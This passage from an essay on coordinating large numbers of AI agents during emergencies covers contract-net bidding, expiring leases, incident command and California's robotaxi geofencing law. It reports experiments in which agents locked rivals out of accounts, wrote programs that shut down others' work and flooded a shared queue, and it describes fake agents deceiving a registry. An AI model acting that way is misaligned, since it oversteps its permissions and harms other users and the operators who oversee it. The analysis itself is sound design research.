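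A program with a task to hand out acts as the task's manager and sends an announcement to the others. The announcement briefly describes the task, states who may bid, lists what a bid must contain, and sets a deadline. Idle programs that qualify can bid. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task to the best bidder, either at the deadline or as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives. The winner becomes the contractor and reports back when finished. If it fails, the manager can announce the task again.

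Smith's example is a simulated sensor network that tracks vehicles. A manager requests data from Area A, and only programs with sensors there may bid. Each bid gives the bidder's position and sensor types, so the manager can choose bidders that together cover the area.

The protocol also covers cases where ordinary bidding would waste time. If the manager has already selected a program, it can award the task directly, as a dispatcher does with Engine 7. If no program bids, the manager can query the others to find out whether they are busy, are ineligible or have ranked other tasks higher, and use the replies to decide whether to wait or relax the requirements. When most programs are busy, those that become free can announce their availability instead of the manager announcing tasks.

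A manager following Smith's protocol doesn't notify losing bidders, because that would greatly increase the number of messages. Sandholm (1993) did notify them in a system that let the dispatch centers of different trucking companies trade deliveries. A center with an unanswered bid had to keep room in its schedule for a delivery it might never get. Personal agents would have the same problem, since an owner who has offered a truck needs to know whether to stay available. A deadline can solve this without extra messages if everyone agrees that a bidder who hasn't heard back by then has lost.

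Recent guides apply the protocol to language models. The sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives agents ten seconds to bid. *LLM-X* (2026) describes an exchange where personal agents negotiate with one another. Depending on the setting, the agent with a task may accept the first valid offer, wait for a limited number of offers, or collect them all before choosing.

### Claims that expire

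Agents can also divide work using a public list of tasks, from which each agent claims a task before starting it. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini), 16 instances of an Anthropic model shared such a list while they wrote a large program. An agent claimed a task by adding a file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the software that merged their work forced the second to choose another. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani) describes a similar shared list in Anthropic's coding product.

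The list helped only when there were separate tasks to claim. When Carlini's agents reached a job that amounted to one giant task, all 16 found the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's work. They made progress again after Carlini changed the tests so that each agent worked on different files. A city that posted "help the evacuation" as a single task could expect agents to duplicate and interfere with one another's work in a similar way.

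A claim also has to end if the claimant disappears. In Carlini's system, an agent removed its own claim when it finished, so an agent that crashed could leave its task locked. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) solved this for computers that share files. A lease gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. The holder can renew it, but if the holder crashes or loses its connection, the lease expires and others can go ahead.

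A shorter lease frees the task sooner after a failure but has to be renewed more often. In Gray and Cheriton's calculations for their file system, a ten-second lease removed about 90% of the checking messages that the computers would have sent without leases, and longer leases removed few more. An agent driving across a city would need a lease lasting minutes.

Facebook later used leases to limit the kind of surge that many agents could cause. When a popular item drops out of fast memory, thousands of requests for it can hit the main database at once. A lease lets one of them fetch the item while the rest wait. *Leases* (2014), a commentary on the 1989 paper, reports that by Facebook's figures the peak fell from 17,000 database queries a second to 1,300.

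### Ten thousand agents and twelve rides

Suppose 12 people in the path of the chlorine have no car, and 10,000 agents notice an appeal for rides. Each agent's owner has a car. All the numbers that follow are assumptions or calculations.

If there is no registry and agents don't hold back, every agent messages the volunteer line and sends its owner's car. The line gets 10,000 messages, and 9,988 of the cars are not needed.

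A lottery among the agents does much better. Each sends its car with a probability of 0.85% and picks one of the 12 people at random. About 85 cars set out, which gives a 99% chance that everyone gets a ride. The surplus is large because the agents choose independently, so when enough cars go out that everyone is likely to get one, some people get a dozen.

A registry that assigns the rides by contract net needs only 12 cars. It posts one announcement, receives bids, sends 12 awards and gets 12 reports of completed rides. If all 10,000 agents bid, the registry still handles 10,025 messages, slightly more than the volunteer line did.

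Whether so many bids overload the registry depends on how it processes them. An ordinary database could store 10,000 short bids within seconds. Processing takes much longer if a language model has to read each bid, for instance to check whether a wheelchair would fit in the car. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) gives typical response times of half a second to five seconds. At two seconds a bid, one model would need more than five and a half hours to read all 10,000 in turn.

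The city can limit bidding in two ways when it announces the rides. It can restrict bids to cars within a mile whose owners have already agreed to drive, which might leave 600 agents. It can also tell each of those agents to bid only if a private random number falls in the lowest 4%. On average 24 would bid, and the chance that fewer than 12 do is below 1%. If that happens, the registry announces the remaining rides again.

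| Method | Messages to and from the city | Cars sent | Time to read bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registry, every agent acts | 10,000 | 10,000 | – |
| No registry, lottery | about 85 | about 85 | – |
| Registry, all agents bid | 10,025 | 12 | 5.6 hours |
| Registry, 600 eligible agents bid | 625 | 12 | 20 minutes |
| Registry, 4% of eligible agents bid | about 49 | 12 | 48 seconds |

Expiring claims add few messages to this total. If each ride takes 20 minutes and a claim lasts five, each driver's agent renews its claim three times, which adds 72 messages for the 12 rides, counting replies. If a car breaks down, the driver's claim lapses within five minutes and the registry gives the ride to one of the spare bidders, who serve the same purpose as crews in a staging area.

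Without such limits, announcements can pile up, as they did in Sandholm's trucking network. The more announcements a dispatch center received, the more bids it had outstanding, and each outstanding bid slowed the processing of the next announcement while more arrived. Sandholm solved the problem by having the centers ignore announcements older than a set limit, since those tasks had probably gone to someone else. *COALESCE* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, also warns that the protocol can congest large networks.

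Deadlines can cause congestion too. Smith's sensors bid just before the deadline so that they could compare as many announcements as possible. If 10,000 agents did the same, their bids would all arrive in the last second.

The table also assumes that every agent obeys the registry. If 1% of the 10,000 ignored it and each sent a car, 100 cars would join the 12 that the city wanted.

### Sharing intentions without a dispatcher

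Agents might not need a registry if they could tell one another how they would react to a change. Under the *Ripple Effect Protocol*, developed at MIT and Cisco, each agent sends its neighbors its decision and a "sensitivity", a short statement of how that decision would change under different conditions. An agent in the chlorine city might report that it is sending a truck but will cancel if ten others offer one. Software combines the neighbors' statements into a few shared quantities, such as a target number of trucks, and each agent considers these in its next decision.

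Chopra, Sharma and colleagues tested this with a simulated fishery in *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025). Twelve agents running on Claude 3 Haiku, an older and fairly weak model, managed fishing companies for eight seasons. Each agent's goal was to maximize its company's profit, but the fish stock would collapse if they all fished hard. In the comparison groups, agents shared their decisions and reasons but not their sensitivities. The protocol raised a measure of sustainability by 25.2% and the health of the fish population by 28.9%. It kept the fishery viable for two seasons longer but did not prevent its collapse.

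A later run with six agents and 35 rounds went better. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the groups with and without the protocol both quickly drove the stock from about 2,500 fish to under 200. The stock stayed low in the group without the protocol and ended at 29. The agents with the protocol cut back at about the same time whenever their stock began to recover, and it rebounded to 701. They also caught more fish (4,480 against 3,454) and earned more ($44,100 against $25,324).

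The early crash is the main difficulty for emergencies. The agents overfished for several rounds before their signals began to help, but a fish stock can grow back. In the chlorine city, the 911 center receives a normal day's calls within five minutes, and by then people who couldn't get through may already be dead.

The protocol also assumes that agents are honest and act in step, which a city could not count on. Chopra could calculate the result of central control in a simulated supply chain, where a controller with full information reached a lower total cost than the agents did with or without the protocol.

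In *Levels of Agentic Coordination*, Chopra (2025) imagines two million agents all trying to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale. A protocol could start working days in advance because everyone knows when the sale begins, whereas a chlorine leak happens without warning.

### Can outside agents join a dispatch system?

None of these systems lets a private AI agent register with a 911 center, receive a task and report back. The New Orleans tool answers callers but assigns no work. The agents in SentinelAI belong to the system and only organize its data. The exchange in LLM-X connects personal agents with one another, and Carlini's agents all worked for one person. Premise 5 therefore holds for the systems described here, though a city may be testing one that does allow this and hasn't announced it.

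The obstacle seems more institutional than technical. A registry for 12 rides would be simple to program, but somebody would have to decide which tasks are suitable for strangers' agents, who is liable if a driver gets hurt, and how to check that the owner agreed. Mutual aid agreements settle these questions for fire crews before an emergency. An AI company could sign a similar agreement with a city on behalf of all its users' agents, which would be far easier than arranging 100,000 separate ones.

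### A registry that fails or believes a lie

Agents need a fallback because a central registry might go down in the same disaster that makes it necessary. If they all act when the registry doesn't reply, they would again send 10,000 cars, and if they all wait, nobody gets a ride. The lottery is a reasonable fallback. It would send about 85 cars, which is too many but manageable, provided the agents had already received the list of 12 people and the right probability.

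A registry that restarts without its records could assign rides that drivers are already on their way to provide. Gray and Cheriton's simplest remedy is for the server to store the length of the longest lease it has granted and, after restarting, wait that long before allowing any conflicting action. If claims last five minutes, the registry would assign no rides for the first five minutes after restarting.

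Smith wanted to avoid dependence on any one machine. In a contract net, any program can manage a task, so one failure can't stop all the negotiations. Each neighborhood could have its own registry, or agents could post tasks themselves. That would also bring in needs the city doesn't know about, such as help for a neighbor who can't get down the stairs. But if thousands of agents posted tasks, the announcements could cause the congestion that Sandholm found.

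Gray and Cheriton's leases protect against participants that crash or lose contact, but not against ones that lie. If an attacker added 90,000 fake agents to the 10,000 real ones, and all of them claimed to be eligible, about 90% of randomly chosen bids would be fake. Each ride the fake agents won would go unserved until the claim lapsed, and the attacker could then bid again. A malicious driver who won a ride would do more harm than one of them.

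Current protocols for communication between agents make this easier because, according to *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, they do not adequately separate an agent's claims about its abilities from what someone else has confirmed. A registry that uses these protocols could not distinguish a nurse's agent from one that merely claims to act for a nurse. Checking identities and licenses in advance would help, but it would exclude people who had never thought of registering before the leak.

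### The first minutes

Some people die before any dispatcher can send help. After the Flint tornado and the Kobe earthquake, people nearby did most of the early rescue work, and many of the boats off Lower Manhattan on September 11 were under way before the Coast Guard called for help. A rule against acting without an assignment would have led to more deaths in all three emergencies.

Dispatchers already use people who are at the scene or nearby. A call taker can tell a caller how to start CPR while an ambulance is on its way. Barron distinguishes this help from convergence because the dispatcher directs it. Some 911 centers also use a phone app, such as PulsePoint, to alert people trained in CPR who are near a cardiac arrest. The alert goes only to people within a short distance, so a large city doesn't send thousands of responders to one patient.

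Agents could follow the same principle by acting first on an emergency in front of them and reporting to the registry afterwards. For software, "in front of them" has to mean that the agent's owner, vehicle or sensor is physically there, because every agent in the country can reach the city's 911 center within a second, wherever it is. An agent that hears its owner choking should call at once, but one that has read about the chlorine leak from two states away can wait for a request.

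## How incident command directs those who arrive

Some responders arrive before anyone has asked for them, and a dispatcher in a call center can't see what they do at the scene. FEMA describes this convergence as "the result of unstructured response to an incident". To provide structure, American emergency services use the Incident Command System (ICS), in which each person reports to one supervisor and everyone follows one plan. ICS works well for trained crews, but sociologists have argued for decades that it is a poor fit for volunteers. AI agents resemble trained crews in some ways and volunteers in others.

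### The fires of 1970

In the fall of 1970, wildfires burned across Southern California for 13 days. They killed 16 people, destroyed about 700 buildings and burned more than half a million acres. Many fire departments sent crews, but the crews followed different chains of command, used different words for the same equipment and often couldn't reach one another by radio. Some supervisors had more people reporting to them than one person could keep track of. Congress then paid the US Forest Service to work with California's state and local fire agencies on a better way to coordinate crews. The result was the Incident Command System (ICS). In 2004 the federal government made it part of a national system for every kind of emergency. States and cities that want federal preparedness grants have to adopt it.

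The captain of the first engine to arrive at the chlorine store takes command because someone has to be in charge. A chief who comes later can take over after a briefing. Each person at the scene answers to one supervisor. If a police sergeant asks a firefighter to move an engine, the firefighter passes the request to her captain instead of acting on it.

Incident command also requires everyone to use the same terms. Some American fire departments use "tanker" for a truck that carries water, while others use it for an airplane that drops water. A commander who asks for a tanker during a wildfire needs to know which will come.

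New arrivals report to a check-in point, where someone records who they are, what they can do and when they came, so the commander can keep track of them. Crews without a task wait in a staging area run by a manager. The parking lot in Watertown had no such manager. Crews leave when the commander releases them, and their home dispatcher then knows they are free again.

A supervisor's span of control is three to seven people or crews, ideally five. If an eighth crew arrives, the supervisor divides the crews into groups and appoints a leader for each. The structure can therefore grow from one captain to thousands of people and shrink again as they go home.

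Many emergencies involve several agencies, each with its own legal duties. At the leak, the fire department stops the gas, the police clear the streets and the health department advises the hospitals. Under unified command, the heads of these agencies agree on one set of objectives and one plan. Each agency keeps authority over its own staff, so a police officer still has only one supervisor.

### Uvalde, 2022

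On May 24, 2022, a gunman entered Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, and opened fire in two connected classrooms. The first officers entered the building within minutes. The gunman shot at them as they approached the classrooms, and they fell back. Officers did not enter the classrooms and kill him until 77 minutes after the first officers arrived. Nineteen children and two teachers died.

About 380 officers from more than 20 agencies came to the school, according to the US Justice Department's *Critical Incident Review* (2024). The chief of the school district's small police force was in effect the commander, but he discarded his radios on arrival and stayed in a hallway, where he had officers look for keys. Nobody set up a working command post. Senior officers from other agencies neither took over nor made sure that somebody else was in charge. Dispatchers relayed that a child was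 calling 911 from inside one of the classrooms, but no leader responded by ordering officers to go in.

The Justice Department's reviewers thought the officers' gravest mistake was to stop treating the gunman as an active shooter and start treating him as a man who had barricaded himself in. Since the Columbine shooting of 1999, American police have been trained that the first officers to arrive should keep moving towards a gunman who is killing people, without waiting for a commander. A handful of officers could have done that without any command structure.

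Uvalde is therefore strong evidence that hundreds of responders can achieve nothing without effective command, but it is also a reason not to teach responders always to wait for orders, because they will all wait if no one gives any. Agents that defer to an incident commander would need a rule for what to do when there isn't one, or they might behave like the ten agents in the gas-leak game, each leaving the report to another.

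### The case against command and control

The sociologists Russell Dynes and Enrico Quarantelli thought emergency planners had borrowed the wrong model. In *Community Emergency Planning* (1994), Dynes traced it to the military and civil defense. Planners who follow it assume that a disaster produces chaos, that ordinary people and local organizations can't cope, and that a strong authority therefore has to take control. But field studies had shown that most victims cope, and that families, firms and churches take on new work. If so, order doesn't collapse and a commander doesn't need to restore it, so a plan should help these groups solve problems together.

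An incident commander has little authority over most of the people who help. Firefighters follow orders because they are trained to and could lose their jobs if they don't. A church group that cooks for evacuees has no such reason to obey, and the commander may not know it exists. Quarantelli distinguished coordination from control for this reason. Two organizations can agree on which shelters each will feed even if neither can give the other orders.

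Disasters also produce new groups, like the New York bicycle couriers who started a snack run, and an organization chart drawn up in advance has no place for them. In 1990, Dynes, Quarantelli and Dennis Wenger asked whether ICS was "a plan for all seasons". They found that fire departments meant quite different things by the term, and that ICS made little provision for volunteers and relief groups.

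Buck, Trainor and Aguirre took a more moderate view in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), which draws on the work of urban search and rescue teams in nine disasters. They considered ICS a partial solution that worked best when its users already formed a community, the work was routine for them, and few new groups or improvised arrangements appeared. Formally adopting the system did not create these conditions where they were missing.

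### How flexible is it?

Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts studied a large California fire department that used ICS every day, and found the system much less rigid than the critics would suggest. In *The Incident Command System* (2001), they describe a structure that officers built up and took apart as an incident changed. People moved between roles, and authority over a decision could pass to whoever knew most about it, whatever their rank. At the chlorine store, that person might be a young hazardous-materials technician. Crews could improvise as long as they kept to the commander's objectives and told others what they were doing. If the approach failed, the commander could pull everyone back and start again with a new structure.

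This answers the charge that command means waiting for detailed orders from above, but not the objection about volunteers, because the firefighters could improvise safely only with shared training and a good idea of what their colleagues would do. Bigley and Roberts studied the kind of organization in which Buck and colleagues also thought the system worked, so the two studies are compatible. Both imply that a commander should give trained crews assignments but use looser methods with everyone else, as Michael Day did when he gave the boats of Lower Manhattan fixed routes.

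### An agent's two supervisors

Agents would find some of these rules easy to follow. An agent can check in within a fraction of a second and won't leave staging out of boredom. A developer can teach every copy of a model the same terms in one update, whereas fire departments needed years. The similarity between copies makes a mass response dangerous, but it also helps a commander, who can see how one copy interprets an order and have a good idea of how the rest will.

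The rule that each responder has one supervisor is harder to apply to personal agents, because they already answer to their owners. Suppose the commander at the chlorine leak wants people south of the river to stay indoors and leave the bridge free for ambulances, but a father there tells his agent to get the family out. If the agent books a car, it defies the commander. If it refuses, it defies the father, who may know something the commander doesn't, such as that his daughter has asthma. Firefighters on duty may have families too, but they have agreed beforehand whose orders come first, which nobody has settled for personal agents.

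Robotaxis are simpler to direct because a company operates the whole fleet. The company can promise an official that its cars will follow instructions, even if that keeps a passenger from crossing the river.

### Six layers for 10,000 agents

If a commander tried to supervise 10,000 agents in groups of five, the lowest layer would need 2,000 supervisors. Those would need 400 above them, then 80, 16, 4 and finally one, which makes six layers and 2,501 supervisors. In general, for *N* agents and a span of *s*,

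supervisors ≈ N/s + N/s² + N/s³ + … ≈ N/(s − 1)

layers ≈ log N / log s, rounded up

| Span of control | Layers | Supervisors for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 2,501 |
| 7 | 5 | 1,670 |
| 43 | 3 | 240 |
| 100 | 2 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 11 |

No city has 2,501 spare supervisors, and the layers also add delay. If each person takes a minute to read an order and pass it on, the commander's order reaches the agents after six minutes, and by then the chlorine city's 100,000 agents have made their calls. Orders also get garbled. If each step passes an order on correctly 99% of the time, an average of about 590 of the 10,000 agents work from a wrong one.

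The limit of about five may reflect human attention in general, not only conditions at a fire. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, summarizes Bogg and Birrell's study of how many automated vehicles one person can monitor. People did best with five and could handle up to nine for a short time. With only three, they tended to interfere because they mistook normal driving for a fault.

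The bill would require one remote worker for every five robotaxis. Waymo would then need up to 600 on duty for its 3,000 cars, instead of about 70. Bogg and Birrell tested only continuous watching, but Waymo's staff mostly wait for a car to send a question, and one person can answer questions from far more cars than they can watch. The state Senate had passed the bill 27–9 by June 2026, when the Assembly committee's analysts called some of its provisions impracticable. An industry association wanted lawmakers to first see how the state's new response-time rules worked.

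### Can software supervise more?

A program can keep track of 10,000 assignments without losing count, so for routine work the span could be as wide as a database allows. A registry that assigns rides to drivers already works this way. What still needs a person is the unusual case, such as an agent whose owner has found an injured stranger on the way to a pickup. The number of people then depends on how often such cases arise and how long each takes:

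people needed = N × questions per agent per minute × minutes per question

If each of the 10,000 agents asks one question an hour and each answer takes a minute, answering them would keep about 167 people busy full time. If software supervisors could settle 95% of the questions, nine people could answer the rest, and each would be responsible for more than 1,100 agents.

The calculation assumes that questions arrive evenly over time. If all the agents meet the same problem at once and software still settles 95% of their questions, the other 500 reach the nine people together, and the last agent waits nearly an hour. Software may also settle fewer of them, because a problem new to one software supervisor is probably new to all its copies. The safe span of control is therefore smaller in an emergency than on an ordinary day.

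Software supervisors might also all misunderstand an order in the same way, whereas people misunderstand it in different ways. If the commander's "hold at the river" is ambiguous, 2,000 copies of one model may all choose the wrong meaning, with no disagreement among them to prompt any copy to ask what the commander meant.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is the best evidence so far on how language-model agents work with and without a hierarchy. Its researchers think agents cooperate well when one uses another as a tool, sending it a clear request and getting back a result, much like a supervisor with a subordinate. They see agents struggle when they have to treat one another as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear ranking.

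A direct test of hierarchy, in which groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, was less encouraging. Some groups were told only to form teams, some were told which kinds of team to form, and others had one agent as chief executive, which assigned work to the rest. The instructions made little difference, and the games were bad in every case.

This is a weak test of incident command. In the largest groups, the chief executive would have had 79 direct subordinates, which ICS would never permit. The executive's title also came from a prompt, and nothing in the published account suggests that software enforced the executive's decisions. Srinivasan and colleagues had more success when they gave one coder the authority to change any part of a program that affected safety.

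In the game experiment, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. With 80 agents, groups running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, mainly because the agents in each group stayed out of each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and finished their changes.

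Peers with conflicting orders did much worse. Anthropic's researchers gave three copies of a model the same piece of software to rewrite, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. Each agent soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. In some runs one agent won by force, and in others the agents apologized, agreed on a truce and asked a human to decide.

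Each model faced 120 of these conflicts. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of them, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Newer models did better, but Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. In an emergency, agents might also do damage before they reach an agreement. Two agents that want the last wheelchair van for their owners are in a similar position, and a joint command would have to decide between them before they started canceling each other's bookings.

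The flexibility that Bigley and Roberts admired, in which authority moves to the person who knows most, works only if the others recognize what that person knows. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four shared favored the wrong option, but the facts each agent held alone, when combined, pointed to the right one. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36% of cases. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached about 85%, and a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. For most models, sending every fact to one decision maker would therefore work better than letting the group discuss them.

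However, false reports can mislead a single decision maker. In another test, one agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. As the lying increased, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. No one had told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, and a commander could at least give that warning.

Agents do not always need a hierarchy. Anthropic's researchers also gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents specialized without being told to. They found 266 flaws, while separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21. However, the group used about four times as much computation and searched more widely. On the same parts of the code, the two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw. As with the boats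 of Lower Manhattan, the work was easy to divide, and one agent's mistake didn't spoil another's work.

When agents competed for limited capacity and could not coordinate, the result was much closer to the chlorine scenario. They had to get jobs through a shared queue, and soon wrote programs that tried 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

None of these experiments involved an emergency or agents with real owners. Anthropic's researchers expect agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models.

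### California's order to robotaxis

California appears to have the first law that gives emergency officials a direct line of command to autonomous fleets. The legislature passed it in 2024 as Assembly Bill 1777, and since July 1, 2026, it has applied to vehicles operating with no human operator inside.

*California § 38751* (2024), as published by Counsel Stack, requires each company to run a phone line for emergency officials whenever its cars are on public roads. A human operator must answer within 30 seconds and know where all the company's cars are and what they are doing. The operator must also be able to stop a car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. Passenger cars must also have a voice link so that a firefighter standing next to one can reach an operator within 30 seconds.

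Police officers, dispatchers and other first responders can also send a geofencing message, which is a stand-down order for an area. The message identifies the place by address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary means, and states how long the order lasts. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company "shall issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified".

The statute gives the company two minutes to issue its instruction, but it doesn't require the cars to clear the area in that time. Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* (2026) opens by wrongly describing a duty to clear the area within 120 seconds. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that state regulations also require cars inside the zone to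 leave and bar others from entering, and that the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars don't comply. The announcement doesn't give a deadline for the cars to leave.

The law avoids the span-of-control problem by making the company responsible for its own fleet. During the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area. An official who wanted all the Waymo cars out of a district would need to send the company only one message, and its software can pass the order to every car at once.

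The statute doesn't require officials to send their messages through the incident commander, as ICS would. A police officer could order cars out of one street while a firefighter two blocks away orders them out of the only street they could use to leave. Agencies can prevent this by agreeing beforehand that one person at each incident will send the messages.

A geofencing message also can only keep cars away. Officials can't use it to ask a fleet to carry people out of a danger zone, even though some of the cars might be the nearest vehicles with empty seats. Officials have no similar way to send instructions to personal agents. The city in the chlorine example could send Waymo an order within minutes, but it couldn't tell 100,000 agents from several companies to stop calling 911.

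### The Fourth of July

Three days after the law took effect, tens of thousands of people came to watch fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic afterwards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and had to wait for tow trucks, but there were no reports of injuries. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 of the cars blocked the show's only parking area for hours. Mayor Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the cars had struggled with the crowds even before the fireworks began. By the end, he wrote, they were blocking key streets, and the gridlock had trapped the city's shuttle buses.

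The cars did not cause all of this. More people came than the city had expected, many of them driving (Barmann, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, 2026). The city's transportation agency apologized and took some responsibility (Barmann, *SFMTA Apologizes as Supervisors Call For Hearing Into July 4th Traffic*, 2026). Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed and that it had worked closely with the city's Emergency Operations Center. Uber put much of the blame on Waymo in a letter to the city, but the two companies compete for passengers there. A city supervisor called a hearing to review the response (KALW, 2026).

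Most likely no official used the new power that night, but no established news outlet appears to have confirmed this. *Live in the Future* reports that nobody issued a geofencing message, but it gives no source and confuses its dates, placing the gridlock both on July 4 and 17 days after the law took effect. Neither KQED's account nor Barmann (2026), *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, mentions such a message, and the passages both quote from Lurie's letter don't accuse Waymo of ignoring one.

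San Francisco may have had no working channel for sending Waymo such a message. After an official gives notice of wanting to send these messages, the company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. If the city gave notice on July 1, Waymo had until mid-August. The law also defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", and a fireworks show that the city had planned hardly fits that definition. *Live in the Future* reports that the state's regulations also cover planned events with closed areas. If that is right, officials could have kept the cars out of the area from the start.

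Timing would have mattered more than the two-minute limit. A car surrounded by other cars can't leave, so an order sent once the streets had filled would have done little except keep more cars from joining. Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first robotaxi in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". An order sent in the afternoon to avoid the area would have kept the line from forming. Incident commanders hold ambulances in staging for much the same reason, since it is easier to call one forward than to get it out of a blocked street.

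Orders from incident command can also fail to reach the cars. A commentary from Stanford CIS, the university's center for internet law, calls for emergency plans that allow for lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. If a disaster takes down the cellular network, a company may receive an official's order but be unable to pass it to its cars. A car that has lost contact would need a rule it can follow by itself, such as finding a safe place to park outside the traffic lanes.

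### A federal bill

On July 28, 2026, Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from the San Francisco area, announced a national version of these rules. Lurie and the city's fire chief supported it, according to The Voice's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026) would also require companies to answer a hotline within 30 seconds at any hour. Its wording on geofencing is stricter than California's. Companies would have to comply with a geofencing notice within two minutes of its issuance, or by a process that the transportation secretary sets. In California, companies have two minutes from when they receive the message, and they only have to instruct their fleet in that time. Under the House bill, cars could drive in the area only to be removed from it. A notice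 could last up to 72 hours, and the agency that sent it could renew it.

The bill would also cover more situations. Officials could issue a notice for an "emergency, disaster, or other safety hazard", which could include a dangerously crowded fireworks show. Companies would have to explain in advance how responders could reach them during floods, evacuations and major civic events. The secretary would have two years to set a minimum standard for moving, disabling and towing the vehicles.

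Waymo supports a common standard for dealing with first responders, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). The bill provides no extra money for training first responders, which Mullin acknowledged was an obstacle. He planned to introduce it formally on July 30. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it as of early December, and if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

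## Rules for developers, operators and emergency services

California law lets officials order a robotaxi fleet out of an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the order on. If one agent in a hundred dialed 911 in the chlorine city, about 400 calls would have arrived by then. Most remedies therefore have to be in place before an emergency. Model developers decide how every copy of a model behaves by default. Operators, the companies that run agents as a service, can limit all their agents at once. Emergency services can publish what they need in a form that agents can act on.

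The table matches each measure to the premise it targets: receivers have limited capacity (1), one event reaches many agents that can act (2), copies decide alike (3), too few or too many agents hold back (4), and nothing allocates the agents (5).

| Who | Measure | Premise | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Tell the user, report once, don't act unasked | 4 | Some emergencies go unreported | Partly in use |
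| Developers | Tests with thousands of instances | 3, 4 | Computing time | Proposed |
| Operators | Random delays and spaced retries | 1 | Slower help | In use in cloud computing |
| Operators | Caps on contacts with one receiver | 4 | Can block a needed call | Common for web traffic, proposed for agents |
| Operators | Automatic cut-offs | 1 | Can cut off a working service | In use in cloud computing |
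| Operators | Surge staffing | 1 | Wages | In use for robotaxis |
| Operators | Rehearsed pause | 2 | Stops useful work too | Proposed for agents |
| Emergency services | Machine-readable requests | 5 | Staff must keep them current | Standards exist, but not for personal agents |
| Emergency services | One verified channel | 5 | No guidance if it fails | In use for public alerts |
| Emergency services | Proof of whom an agent acts for | 5 | Privacy | Early use on the web |

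### What an agent should do unasked

An agent that notices an emergency outside its task should tell its user, report once if it has seen something new, and take no part in the response unless someone asks it to. For example, an agent sorting a plumber's invoices when the chlorine bulletin arrives should tell the plumber and go back to the invoices. It has no reason to call 911, because the fire department wrote the bulletin.

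OpenAI and Anthropic already have rules that come close to covering mass responses by AI agents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, bars them from making themselves "an enforcer of laws or morality". It also requires an agent to keep to a scope agreed with its user, which covers what it may do, what it may spend and when it must ask. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) holds unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones.

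These rules don't settle the chlorine case, because the city's agents have been instructed to look after the family and help others where possible. Calling 911, booking cars and giving to a relief fund all arguably fall within that instruction. OpenAI also wants agents to limit the disruption they cause to people other than the user, but the disruption from any single call is tiny. A developer would have to state that a general instruction to help others means asking the owner before contacting an emergency service.

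"Report once" also needs a precise meaning, since 5,000 instances that each report once still send 5,000 reports. An agent should pass on only what it has observed itself, not what another agent has reported. *The Agent Paged Me at 3 AM* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes what happens in a company's software when agents don't follow this rule. One agent posts a summary of a fault, three others mistake the summary for a new fault and notify their own owners, and "one alert becomes seventeen". In another example, an agent gets no answer from the engineer on call, so it pages the manager too, and within about 20 minutes it has paged several people who can't fix anything.

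Limiting an agent to one message can lose the only report of a fire. Amigo's *Runtime Safety*, the documentation for a commercial agent platform, describes automated messages that the software sends at most once. If a brief fault stops one, it may never arrive unless the customer checks and resends it. A safer method is to give each report a unique number and resend it until the receiver confirms it. The receiver discards any copy with a number it already has, so repeated attempts count as one report.

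The default needs an exception for a user in immediate danger. OpenAI's rules allow no action outside the agreed scope, even one that seems to be in the user's interest, so the scope has to include the emergency call. The agent could sound an alarm first and call if the user doesn't cancel within 20 seconds, as Apple's crash detection does. If 100 agents in the chlorine city wrongly decided that their users were in danger and 80 of those users canceled, the agents would still make 20 false calls. The alarm would also make each of the 40 people breathing the gas wait 20 seconds longer for their agent to call.

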